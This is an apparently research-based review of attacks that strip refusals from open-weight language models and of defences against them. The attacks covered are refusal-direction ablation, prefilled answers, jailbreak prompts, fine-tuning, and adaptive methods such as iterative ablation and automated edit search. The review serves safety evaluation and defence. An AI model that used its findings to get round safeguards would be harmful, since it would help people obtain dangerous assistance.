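TAR's failures were spread over more versions of the edit. On AdvBench, the version that did best on the validation set got harmful answers to 30% of requests, compared with 68% for all 96 versions together. On HarmBench, a random version got harmful answers to 30%, compared with 29% with no intervention, so the typical edit had almost no effect. Much of the rise to 77% with all 96 versions could come from giving the model 96 chances to fail. Sampling the unedited model 96 times, or ablating random directions, would show how much.

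Larger models did not need more attempts. Twenty random versions achieved about two-thirds of the full search's success rate in both the 1B and 8B models with added defences. However, the paper reports results for these smaller budgets only for ablation without a prefill.

### Conflicting figures for TAR

The paper's results for TAR are inconsistent. For ablation of the 8B model on HarmBench, the success rate is 33% in the comparison of four conditions but 77% in the comparison of budgets, though both should come from the same search. Five random versions of the edit already reached 52%, so 33% can't be the result of a full search on the same model.

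If 77% is correct, adding the prefill lowered the rate by 39 points, to 38%. But if the 33% and the 38% both come from a different run, the prefill raised the rate by 5 points. These figures are therefore no evidence on whether the interventions compound. On AdvBench, the two figures for ablation are 62% and 68%, and the combined rate of 43% is well below both.

Two sets of results for the 1B SEAM model also conflict, but both show a large increase in the rate on BeaverTails, from 38% to 61% in one and from 23% to 75% in the other. The overall ranges also differ slightly between versions of the paper. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, which appears to be the ICML 2026 version, gives 16% to 97% for defended models, while the October abstract gives 16% to 96%.

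The choice of judge matters more than any of these discrepancies. In a separate comparison of defences, Kuo and colleagues used another classifier, BeaverDam-7B, on held-out BeaverTails requests. The success rates for ablation of the 8B models, in per cent, were:

| Defence | HarmBench classifier | BeaverDam-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 99 |
| SEAM | 73 | 98 |
| TAR | 26 | 83 |

TAR looks like a strong defence against ablation under the HarmBench classifier but a weak one under BeaverDam-7B. Young cites the BeaverDam-7B comparison when reporting that defences against fine-tuning still allowed attack success rates of 79% to 98%.

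BeaverDam-7B may have produced many false alarms, which add up over 96 attempts, or the HarmBench classifier may have missed harmful answers. Human labels on a sample of the answers would help determine which classifier made more errors.

TAR also made the model less capable before any attack. The 8B version scored 47.4% on MMLU, compared with 68.0% for the model without an added defence. After ablation, its answers to ordinary instructions were less similar to reference answers. Some of TAR's apparent resistance may therefore come from the model being less able to answer any request usefully.

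*TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for modified models, limits how much of a model's ability an attack may destroy. Without such a limit, a model can look dangerous because it stops refusing, even if it has lost much of the ability that would make its answers useful to an attacker.

### Possible reasons for the losses

Nobody has yet tested why a prefill sometimes makes ablation less effective. The fixed opening may make the 96 attempts too similar. If each version of the edit had an independent 5% chance of getting a harmful answer to any request, at least one of the 96 would succeed on about 99% of requests. If a prefill made every version give nearly the same answer, and that answer was harmful for half of the requests, the average attempt would be ten times as successful, but the full search would succeed on only about 50% of requests.

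This idea would fit TAR, whose failures were spread over many versions of the edit. It is less convincing for SEAM on AdvBench, where a single version succeeded on 84% of requests. Comparing the average success rate per attempt with and without the prefill would test it.

The defences may also be responsible. SEAM directly makes the harmful answers in its training data less likely, and TAR trains attacked copies to prefer refusals to such answers. If many of those answers begin by agreeing to the request, a prefill may steer the model towards the text that training suppressed most. An ablated model that writes its own opening might avoid that text. This explanation is consistent with the 8B model without an added defence, where the prefill caused no loss on any benchmark, but it doesn't account for the large gain in the 3B SEAM model.

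Another possibility is that the fixed opening suits some requests badly and leads to vague or garbled answers, which the judge labels harmless. The wording of a prefill can matter, as the share of harmful requests refused ranged from 0% to 37% across six agreeable openings that Kwon tested. Reading the failed answers would show whether the models had refused, produced nonsense or written something harmless.

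The edit might also interfere with the prefill. In one of Kwon's experiments, replacing the activation at the start of a prefilled answer made the model refuse every time, even when the replacement was an average from harmless requests. But ablating one direction in one layer is a much milder change. Such interference could explain why a prefill adds nothing, but not why the success rate falls below that of ablation alone.

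### Other studies that use both methods

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, an ICML 2026 workshop paper, examines attacks that require no training. It covers Qwen3.5-9B, SafeLM-1.7B and a version of Llama-3.2-1B with a self-destructive defence of the same type as SEAM. SafeLM's developers built safety into its pretraining instead of relying only on later fine-tuning.

One study tested refusal ablation and, separately, a malicious system prompt combined with a prefilled answer. It did not combine ablation with a prefill. Both attacks substantially increased harmful answers, which adds to the evidence that defences against fine-tuning don't stop attacks that take fewer resources. Determining whether the system prompt and the prefill compound would also require the success rate of each alone.

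In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) applied ablation and prefilling to the same models, but to study whether a model can recognise that someone has tampered with its answer. After each answer, they asked the model whether it had meant to say that. On requests where the prefill had changed whether the model refused, ten models with 3 to 70 billion parameters said they had intended an average of 25% of the prefilled answers.

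The researchers then ablated the refusal direction in six of the models. Before ablation, these models said they had written their own answers more often than they said so of prefilled ones, but afterwards the difference almost disappeared. Ablating a random direction also reduced the difference in most cases, so the refusal direction does not fully explain the drop. A developer who relies on a model to report tampering should expect that check to fail once someone has ablated the model.

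## Training models to withstand activation edits

TAR and SEAM protect refusals against fine-tuning but not against ablation. Researchers have designed other defences against ablation. Some apply the edit during training, some rearrange the model's activations so that the edit does not remove refusals, and some change what the model learns in pretraining.

These defences also help test the claim about stacked interventions, because when a model withstands ablation, a second intervention can still have a measurable effect.

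### Rehearsing the edit

Refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT) ablates the refusal direction while training the model to refuse harmful requests, so the model must learn to refuse without it. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) tested a released version of Llama-3-8B with this training. With the refusal direction ablated, it gave harmful answers to 4% of requests, compared with 85% for the ordinary model. But the ReFAT version also refused about 40% of the harmless but suspicious-looking requests in XSTest, up from 5%.

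DeepRefusal, from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, adds a rehearsal of prefill attacks. It works as follows:

1. The researchers compute one refusal direction in the original model and keep it fixed.
2. In each training batch, they pick layers at random, then tokens at random within those layers, and ablate the direction there. Each layer and each token has a 50% chance, so the edit reaches about a quarter of the places it could.
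3. For some harmful requests, they also insert the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer.
4. With the ablation in place, they train the model to give the right response, which is a refusal for a harmful request and a normal answer for a harmless one.

If $x$ is the request, $y$ the right response and $z$ the inserted harmful opening, training minimises the average of

$$-0.2\,\log P(y \mid x, z)\;-\;0.8\,\log P(y \mid x)$$

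Both probabilities come from the partly ablated model, and the first term applies only to harmful requests. A model that relied on the refusal direction alone would keep doing badly on this measure, so training pushes it to base its refusals on other information too.

The table gives attack success rates in per cent, before and after this training. The training data included no CodeAttack prompts.

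| Model | Ablation | Prefill | GCG | CodeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 92.5 → 0.2 | 86.8 → 0.4 | 24 → 2 | 87.1 → 0.2 |
| Llama-2 7B | 90.4 → 36.9 | 30.1 → 0.0 | 34 → 6 | 49.0 → 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Not reported | 95.8 → 0.2 | 82 → 8 | 86.5 → 73.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 78.9 → 0.0 | 17.5 → 0.0 | 46 → 0 | 89.6 → 0.0 |

These are large improvements, with two exceptions. Ablation still worked on more than a third of requests to Llama-2, and CodeAttack still worked on nearly three-quarters of requests to Mistral.

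DeepRefusal training changed MMLU scores by less than one point. Scores on MT-Bench, which rates conversation out of 10, fell in all four models, including a drop from 6.9 to 5.9 in Llama-3. The trained models refused between 8.5% (Mistral) and 30.5% (Gemma) of harmless requests chosen to look suspicious. Xie and colleagues don't report how often the original models refused these requests, so it is unclear how many of the refusals the training caused.

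Ablation during training also has to be fairly frequent. When each layer and token had a 30% chance of ablation, the attack still succeeded on 73.5% of requests to Llama-3. At a 50% chance, it succeeded on 3.3%. Raising the chance to 100% reduced the attack's success rate little further, and false refusals reached 49.5%.

Kuo and colleagues propose a lighter method, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), to address the weakness they found in TAR and SEAM. During training, ART searches for the layer where ablation makes harmful answers most likely. It then ablates that layer and adjusts the original weights to make those answers less likely in the ablated model. They designed ART as an add-on for other defences.

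### Hiding the refusal direction

Rehearsal leaves the refusal direction easy to find and tries to make losing it less damaging. INSEP, from Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, tries to stop the attacker from finding a useful direction at all. It trains the model to make harmful and harmless requests overlap along the difference-in-means vector. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, and select the 64 of each that are easiest to tell apart.
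2. Compute the refusal direction from the selected requests, as an attacker would.
3. Measure how well that direction separates the two groups.
4. Adjust a small set of added weights to reduce the separation, while keeping the model's behaviour the same.

The measure of separation in one layer is

$$d = \frac{(m_{\text{harmful}} - m_{\text{harmless}})^2}{s^2_{\text{harmful}} + s^2_{\text{harmless}}}$$

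where $m$ is a group's average position along the refusal direction and $s^2$ is its variance. If harmful requests average 7, harmless ones average 2 and both variances are 1, then $d$ is 25/2, or 12.5. If training moves the averages to 4.5 and 4, $d$ falls to about 0.13, and the groups overlap almost completely.

On its own, this objective could destroy refusal, since a model that could not tell the groups apart would treat them alike. Three further losses prevent this by training the model to keep refusing the harmful requests it already refused, to keep answering harmless ones, and to refuse even after an agreeable prefill. The model therefore has to represent the distinction in some other form.

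Measurements on Llama-3.2-1B suggest that it does. After training, the refusal direction separated new harmful and harmless requests no better than chance, but a different direction still separated them almost perfectly. Ablating that direction did not restore harmful answers, so it probably reflects what the requests are about rather than the decision to refuse.

Brugere and colleagues also retrained six earlier defences and attacked them all in the same way. The table shows average harmfulness scores, from 0 to 1, for Qwen2.5-7B.

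| Attack | No defence | INSEP | ART | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ablation | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| Ablation of several local directions | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Automated search for the best edit | 0.85 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Prefilled answer | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.53 |

INSEP left the MMLU score unchanged and raised false refusals only from 5% to 6%. Across eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, it cut the average harmfulness score from 0.50 to 0.08. False refusals were highest in Phi-4, at about 22%.

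The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the other defences, since INSEP's developers ran the tests and trained each of the others at its published default settings. ReFAT did far better as a released model in Muhamed and colleagues' tests than it did here. But they too got a poor result when they retrained it on Mistral-7B, where ablation succeeded on 58% of requests, compared with only 8% for Qwen3-8B. ReFAT therefore seems to depend heavily on the model and the training recipe.

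Muhamed and colleagues instead give the attacker a false target. They overwrite or modify a few little-used neurons in the MLP layers. When a harmful request triggers the refusal signal, these neurons add a large vector perpendicular to the refusal direction. This decoy dominates the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless requests, so the attacker ablates mostly the decoy and leaves more of the real refusal mechanism in place.

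Optimising the decoys took about two minutes on one GPU, and the rest of the model stayed frozen. In Llama-3-8B, the decoys cut ablation's success rate from 85% to 2%. The MMLU score fell from 68.1 to 66.8, and false refusals on XSTest rose from 5% to 8%. A further correction brought false refusals below 1%. In five other model families, ablation succeeded on at most 8% of requests.

The training method in *HARC* also changes the geometry of refusal, but its purpose is to stop jailbreak prompts. Some jailbreaks lower only one of the model's harmfulness and refusal signals, so HARC trains the model to produce both together. It penalises activations on harmful requests unless they point far enough along both the harmfulness and refusal directions, and activations on harmless requests if they point along either. It applies the same rule to the model's answers, because a disguised request may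 become recognisable as harmful only once the model starts writing.

Across four jailbreaks, the average harmfulness rating fell from 0.43 to 0.09 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.63 to 0.13 in Qwen2.5 7B. CodeAttack was again the exception; its rating fell only from 0.35 to 0.29. Its prompts produce low readings on both directions, so there is little signal to strengthen. Average ability scores barely changed, and false refusals on XSTest fell from 11% to 3.5% in the Llama model.

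*HARC* reports no tests against activation edits. Its training brings the harmfulness and refusal directions closer together in the layers it targets, so ablating one could also remove part of the other. HARC might therefore make ablation more effective.

Another method, Extended-Refusal, spreads each refusal over more tokens. This should help if refusals are easy to remove partly because they all start with the same few words. But according to Brugere and colleagues' survey of defences, its developers tested it on three models against only one kind of ablation, and didn't compare it with any other defence.

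### Changing what the model learns first

Safety pretraining keeps the usual objective of predicting the next token but changes the text. Its developers took SmolLM2, a general open model with 1.7 billion parameters, as the basis for a series of versions that add these ingredients in different combinations:

1. They score the training text for harmfulness and keep only the safe part.
2. They rewrite unsafe passages as educational or cautionary ones and add them back.
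3. They add tags that mark harmful content.
4. They add conversations in which a harmful request meets a refusal.

Training models to withstand activation edits is meant to make safety part of how they represent a subject, rather than a superficial change added by later training. Removing any single direction from their activations should then not undo all of their safety behavior.

*A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests per model. It compared six versions from the series and four general models, each with and without ablation. The version with filtered and rewritten text refused the most harmful requests before ablation, but lost many of those refusals afterward. Adding tags or refusal conversations made the refusals more durable, and the version with all four ingredients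 lost the fewest. False refusals stayed low throughout. The study did not measure other abilities.

The result is encouraging, but the attack was probably weak. Qwen3 lost no refusals in this study, whereas Muhamed and colleagues got harmful answers to 91% of requests from an ablated Qwen3-8B. The method Agnihotri and colleagues describe for finding the refusal direction may explain the difference. They subtract each group's average from its activations, then take the direction in which the remainder varies most. That subtraction removes the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, which ablation normally targets. If their code matches the description, the edit may have missed the refusal direction in some models, including the safety-pretrained ones that seemed to resist it.

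### Defences against two interventions at once

Researchers have tested most of these defences against several attacks, but almost always one at a time. The table lists the tests in the studies above.

| Defence | Ablation | Prefill | Jailbreak prompts | Ablation with prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFAT | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepRefusal | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| ART | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
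| INSEP | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Decoy directions | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| HARC | No | No | Yes | No |
| Extended-Refusal | Yes | No | No | No |
| Safety pretraining | Yes | No | No | No |

DeepRefusal comes closest to training against a combined attack, because its training sometimes ablates the refusal direction and inserts a harmful opening in the same example. But Xie and colleagues did not test the two together after training.

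Kuo and colleagues did test ART against a combination, in a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters. The attack success rates on BeaverTails, in per cent, were:

| Defence | Neither | Prefill | Ablation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 20 | 93 | 96 |
| ART | 0 | 5 | 49 | 67 |
| SEAM | 7 | 16 | 80 | 76 |
| SEAM with ART | 0 | 2 | 64 | 68 |
| TAR | 5 | 4 | 76 | 66 |
| TAR with ART | 0 | 1 | 55 | 56 |

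ART helped in every condition. The reductions in this table range from 3 to 44 percentage points, whereas the paper's abstract reports 10% to 20%.

The second row fits the claim about stacked interventions. ART alone cut the success rate of ablation by 44 points, but that of ablation combined with prefilling by only 29. At least 13% of the requests succeeded only with both interventions. Testing ART against ablation and prefilling separately would have made the defence look stronger than it was.

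The pattern did not repeat when ART was added to another defence. Adding the prefill raised ablation's success by 4 points with SEAM and 1 point with TAR, increases that could be due to chance. The ablation figures are again best-of-N scores.

ART raised the undefended model's refusals of ordinary instructions from zero to 11%, although it lowered TAR's from 13.5% to 5%. Some of ART's apparent safety may also come from unhelpful answers. When Brugere and colleagues sent 500 harmful requests to an ART version of Llama-3.2-1B, at least 163 of the replies were evasive, and most of those claimed not to understand. In these cases, the model still gave no harmful answers when the researchers repeated the request or asked it to continue. But a model that claims not to understand is also less useful for harmless work, and a judge rated only 67% of this version's replies as direct answers, compared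 with 99% for the original.

### Whether protection transfers

If training against one intervention also protected a model against others, developers would not have to anticipate every combination. Xie and colleagues' tests on Llama-3 8B give the clearest evidence, because they add the two parts of DeepRefusal separately to the same refusal training. The attack success rates, in per cent, were:

| Training | Ablation | Prefill | GCG | CodeAttack |
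|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal examples only | 83.5 | 82.7 | 62 | 58.8 |
| With harmful openings | 77.7 | 3.0 | 50 | 46.7 |
| With random ablation | 0.0 | 83.7 | 50 | 5.2 |
| With both | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.2 |

Training against prefills hardly helped against ablation, and training against ablation did not help at all against prefills. This makes sense if the two attacks exploit different weaknesses, as the earlier evidence on prefilling suggested. A model that has learned to refuse with its refusal direction ablated may still not have learned to refuse halfway through an answer.

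Protection did transfer to some jailbreak prompts. Training with random ablation cut CodeAttack's success from 59% to 5%, although the training included no such prompts. Each part of the training alone lowered GCG's success from 62% to only 50%, but together they lowered it to 2%. GCG searches for a suffix that both weakens refusal and makes the model open with agreement, so it may get around either protection alone. The GCG tests used at most 100 requests, but the gap is too large to be explained by chance.

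Models trained to resist ablation can become more vulnerable to other attacks. In Brugere and colleagues' tests of Qwen2.5-7B, ART cut the harmfulness score under ordinary ablation from 0.80 to 0.16 but raised it under prefilling from 0.10 to 0.30. With ReFAT, the prefilling score rose to 0.53. Including prefills in ReFAT's training lowered it to 0.20, still above the undefended model's 0.10.

The decoys worked better against some jailbreak methods than others. In Llama-3-8B, GCG's success fell from 28% to 2%, but PAIR's fell only from 55% to 38%. This fits the earlier finding that GCG's suffixes suppress the refusal signal, while PAIR mainly makes a request look harmless. A defence that preserves the refusal mechanism can do little if the model doesn't detect that a request is harmful. ReFAT fits this explanation less well, because it left GCG's success at 31% in the same tests.

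Fine-tuning is a further option for anyone who has downloaded a model, and defences against ablation offer little protection from it. Kuo and colleagues tested both attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, with BeaverDam-7B as the judge:

| Defence | Success of fine-tuning (%) | Success of ablation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6 | 99 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65 |
| TAR with ART | 43.0 | 67 |

ART lowered the success rate of ablation by 34 points but had no effect on fine-tuning attacks. TAR, which trains the model against fine-tuning attacks, helped more against them than against ablation. Combining the two defences kept most of the benefit of each and worked better than either alone, but attacks still succeeded 67% of the time.

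*TamperBench* supports the same conclusion. After malicious fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B with TAR refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. Several defences that work on the model's activations refused between 9% and 13%, so they gave almost no protection against an attack that retrains the weights.

INSEP has the same limitation. On Llama-3.2-1B, 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning brought the harmfulness score to 0.72 with INSEP and 0.73 without it, although INSEP had cut the score under the worst ablation attack from 0.83 to 0.15. *HARC* reports that about 160 harmful training examples are enough to undo its protection, and suggests that a change confined to two directions is easier to reverse than a broader one. If so, the narrow change that spares the model's other abilities also makes the defence fragile.

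### Attackers who adapt

Developers usually test a defence on the attack they trained it to resist. Brugere and colleagues' survey found that no earlier defence against ablation had been tested against more than one ablation attack. A good result may therefore show only that the model has learned to withstand one particular edit.

Models trained with DeepRefusal and INSEP can evidently resist more than one fixed vector. Xie and colleagues tried five ways of finding the refusal direction, including perpendicular and independent directions like those of Wollschläger and colleagues. The attacks succeeded on at most 1.3% of requests to the DeepRefusal version of Llama-3, compared with 47% to 93% for the original. Brugere and colleagues computed the direction from a set of harmful requests unrelated to INSEP's training data, and the harmfulness score on Llama-3.2-1B stayed at 0.03.

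But attackers can adapt in other ways. Muhamed and colleagues tested an attacker who ablates a direction, computes a new one in the edited model, ablates that too, and continues for up to eight rounds. They also used Heretic, a public tool that automatically searches for the most effective weight edit. The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3-8B, in per cent. Circuit Breakers and RepBend are earlier defences that train the model to move its activations on harmful text away from their usual position.

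| Defence | Ordinary ablation | Automated search | Worst of eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 89 | Not reported |
| Circuit Breakers | 1 | 24 | 75 |
| ReFAT | 4 | 85 | 60 |
| RepBend | 5 | 1 | 58 |
| Decoy directions | 2 | 18 | 65 |

(For the eight rounds, the researchers used a version with eight groups of decoys.)

Under ordinary ablation, at most 5% of requests succeeded against any of the four defences. Repeating the calculation raised that to between 58% and 75%. ReFAT also failed against the automated search, while RepBend withstood it almost completely, so neither test can replace the other. The eight rounds also lowered the quality of the models' other answers. ReFAT's MT-Bench score fell as low as 2.5 in the first round, so its lower attack success partly reflects damage to the model. With decoys, the score stayed at 5.8 or above, which would still leave an attacker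 with a fairly usable model.

Removing many directions at once also worked better against decoys. With a single group of decoys, attack success was 4% when the attacker removed one direction and 39% when the attacker removed sixteen. Spreading the decoys over more groups protects better against an attacker who removes many directions. It also makes each decoy weaker, which helps an attacker who removes only one, so the defender has to guess which attack to expect.

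INSEP's main weakness was at token positions that its standard version does not cover. That version hides the refusal direction at the last token of the prompt. When Brugere and colleagues let the attacker search the last five tokens as well as the layers, the worst harmfulness score on Llama-3.2-1B reached 0.33, compared with 0.80 for the undefended model. Training INSEP on all five positions lowered that score to 0.13. They did not test an attacker who searches for a new direction by optimising it on the defended model, a method Wollschläger and colleagues used on ordinary models.

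An attacker may also have the original model. When Xie and colleagues tested Llama-3 8B with Circuit Breakers, ablating a direction computed from the defended model succeeded on 1% of requests, while ablating one computed from the original model succeeded on 48%. The defence had made the direction hard to find, but the model still depended on it.

This is an obvious risk for decoys, which also work by distorting the attacker's calculation. Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker never sees the model without decoys. This assumption can hold only if the developer adds them before the first release. If a model is already public, as Llama-3-8B is, an attacker could compute the direction from the original or simply attack the original.

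## What safety claims about open-weight models can rest on

A developer who publishes a model's weights might claim that the model refuses harmful requests as released, that it keeps refusing after tampering, or that it lacks the ability to do serious harm even when it complies. Each claim needs different evidence, and combining activation edits with adversarial prompts affects each one differently.

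| Claim | Evidence it needs | What combined interventions do to it |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses as shipped | Plain harmful requests and jailbreak prompts, sent to the unmodified model | Combined prompt techniques can disprove it, but activation edits can't, because the edited model is no longer the one shipped |
| It keeps refusing after tampering | Tests of each intervention alone and together, by attackers who adapt | A single combination that works disproves it |
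| It lacks the ability | Ability tests after someone has removed the refusals, trained the model further and given it relevant documents | Some reveal ability that refusals had hidden, and others add ability |

The first two claims can differ widely, as they do for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from August 2025. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports safe answers to 98% or 99% of harmful requests combined with known jailbreaks. When Struppek and colleagues prefilled the model's final answer, it failed to respond safely to nearly every request, though they allowed many attempts at each. Both results can be correct because OpenAI tested the model under its normal settings, but only the prefill result describes what someone who has downloaded the model can do.

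It is hard to show that a model keeps refusing after tampering. Someone with the weights can use a jailbreak prompt, a prefilled answer, an activation edit, fine-tuning or any mixture of these, which makes 15 possible attacks before counting the settings of each. A developer can test only some of them, and any one that works is enough for an attacker. In *TamperBench*, at least one form of tampering worked on each of 21 models while lowering a general ability score by no more than a tenth.

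The claim about ability doesn't depend on refusals, but refusals can distort the tests. GPT-OSS scored zero on one set of written questions about biological threats because it declined to answer. After OpenAI's researchers trained it to stop refusing and to do better at biology, it scored above the human expert baseline.

### Compliance and competence

A judge that labels an answer harmful rarely has the expertise to tell whether the instructions in it would work. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. They trained or instructed Llama 3.1 models to refuse harmless questions about mathematics or biology, then jailbroke the models and graded their answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school mathematics problems to mention things like bombs, which triggered the model's own refusals.

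They call the loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax:

$$\text{tax} = \frac{a_{\text{original}} - a_{\text{jailbroken}}}{a_{\text{original}}}$$

Here $a_{\text{original}}$ is the model's accuracy before refusal training, and $a_{\text{jailbroken}}$ is its accuracy on the questions it answers after the jailbreak. If accuracy falls from 90% to 72%, the tax is 20%.

Attacks with similar success rates reduced the model's accuracy by very different amounts. Filling the prompt with many examples of compliant answers caused almost no loss, while PAIR and TAP, which rewrite the request, reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. A nearly useless attack would therefore look as dangerous as a very effective one if they were compared by success rate alone.

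The loss of ability that jailbreaks cause shrinks as models improve. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's Claude models, using five sets of science questions. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, with its longest reasoning setting, lost 7.7%. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, advise developers not to count on a meaningful loss of ability when arguing that a frontier model is safe.

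Jailbreaks probably reduce accuracy even less in open-weight models of similar ability. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks hide the request in a cipher that the model has to decode before answering. Ciphers can help an attacker get past the classifiers around a hosted model, which someone running downloaded weights doesn't face. The jailbreaks without ciphers reduced accuracy by less than 10% in every model above Haiku 4.5.

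Jailbreaks may still reduce performance more on harder tasks. Across all the models, the average loss was 12% on a question set that mostly tests recall and 22% on one that requires a lot of reasoning. In a preliminary test with a few of the jailbreaks, Opus 4.6 lost 40% on an agentic task.

Refusal ablation does not disguise the request, so what the model can do afterwards depends mainly on what it could do before. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) asked three coding models to add a known type of security flaw to safe programs. The purpose was defensive, since such examples can train software that detects flaws. Automatic tools screened the results, and two of the researchers checked every program the tools flagged.

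| Model | Requests refused before ablation | Flaw added successfully after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | Almost none | 25–48% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 73% in one set of programs, 5% in another | 89–90% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 100% | 88–97% |

Ablation brought refusals to zero or nearly zero in all three models. The smallest model had rarely refused even before ablation, so its failures reflect a lack of skill. The test covered a single well-known flaw, and the prompts explained how to introduce it, so the larger models' high scores don't show that they could plan an attack.

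*Ablating Safety* (Isaac and Gervais, 2026) found an even wider gap between compliance and skill in three Qwen models with at most 3 billion parameters. Removing refusals by ablation raised the average score on legitimate security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50, but it raised the share of harmful requests that the models answered from 10% to 47%, or from about 3 to 14 of 30 answers. Fine-tuning on security tasks raised the score to 0.87 and left harmful compliance at 13%. Since fine-tuning added much more skill to these small models than ablation did, a test of whether a model lacks an ability has to include further training.

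Compliance can also be uneven. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* reports that an edited model did not necessarily comply with every task in the subject the edit targeted, although general knowledge scores held up at every strength of ablation.

An attack success rate overstates the danger when a task is beyond the model's ability. It is a better measure of danger for tasks that take little skill, such as writing a scam email.

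### What developers test before release

OpenAI's tests of GPT-OSS went further than measuring refusals. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They then did what this attacker might do:

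1. They used reinforcement learning to reward answers to harmful requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, while scores on a difficult science test held up.
2. They trained the model on biology problems and gave it a web browser.
3. They separately trained it on hacking challenges, with a browser and a command line.

A model meets OpenAI's threshold for "High" risk in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The researchers compared the fine-tuned GPT-OSS with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had placed below this threshold. GPT-OSS scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the rest. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average.

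The hacking training made little difference. GPT-OSS had never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. Neither GPT-OSS nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. These results describe models from mid-2025 and do not apply to the more capable ones released since.

The researchers did not test activation edits or prefilled answers. This matters little for measuring ability, because fine-tuning had already removed nearly all refusals. They did test the important combination of retraining a model and letting it look things up. Their main omission was further pretraining on the documents OpenAI had filtered out, which they acknowledge might have made the model more capable.

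According to Wallace and colleagues, other recent open-weight releases, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, came with harm estimates based on how often the released model refuses. These estimates support only the claim about the model as shipped. Much of the evidence on tampering, including that on leading Chinese models, comes from outside researchers. The table shows which interventions some of these tests cover.

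| Tests by | Models | Jailbreak prompts | Prefill | Ablation | Fine-tuning | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace and colleagues and the model card | GPT-OSS | Yes | No | No | Yes | Fine-tuning with web browsing |
| Struppek and colleagues | 50 models, including DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and Qwen | No | Yes | Three models | No | None |
| Young | Ten models, including Qwen3.8 and Gemma 4 | No | No | Yes | No | None |
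| Kuo and colleagues | Small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ablation with a prefill |

The tests that combine ablation with a prefill cover only models with up to 8 billion parameters. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* calls for developers to test prompts, activations and weights before every release, which would at least provide results for each type of intervention on its own.

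### Keeping the ability out of the model

A developer can try to make a model incapable of certain harms by filtering its pretraining data. In the largest open experiment of this kind, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. One filter removed every document flagged by a keyword list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. Another used a classifier to review some of the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

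The filtered models scored no better than chance on questions about the removed subjects when there were no multiple-choice options to guess from. Their other abilities showed no clear loss. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back, although it quickly undid the Circuit Breakers defence.

The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, over ten times as much as the best defences added after pretraining. But Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that such a run costs only about $50, assuming the attacker already has suitable text. Getting that text may be the larger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the datasets and tests they relied on cost more than $200,000 to make, and that truly dangerous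 material would be harder to collect.

Data filtering can be more precise if it removes individual tokens rather than whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Filtering had a stronger effect in larger models, and it resisted harmful fine-tuning ten times better than a leading method for removing knowledge after pretraining. The researchers could still train the filtered models to refuse medical questions, so a developer can combine filtering with refusal training.

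Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend with size in models trained on protein sequences. They removed viral proteins from the training data and measured how well the models predicted the effects of mutations. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, those trained on the filtered data improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered models on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. However, fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored the lost performance and cost at most about $80 for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, but these models are small, and nobody knows whether it would become prohibitive for a large language model.

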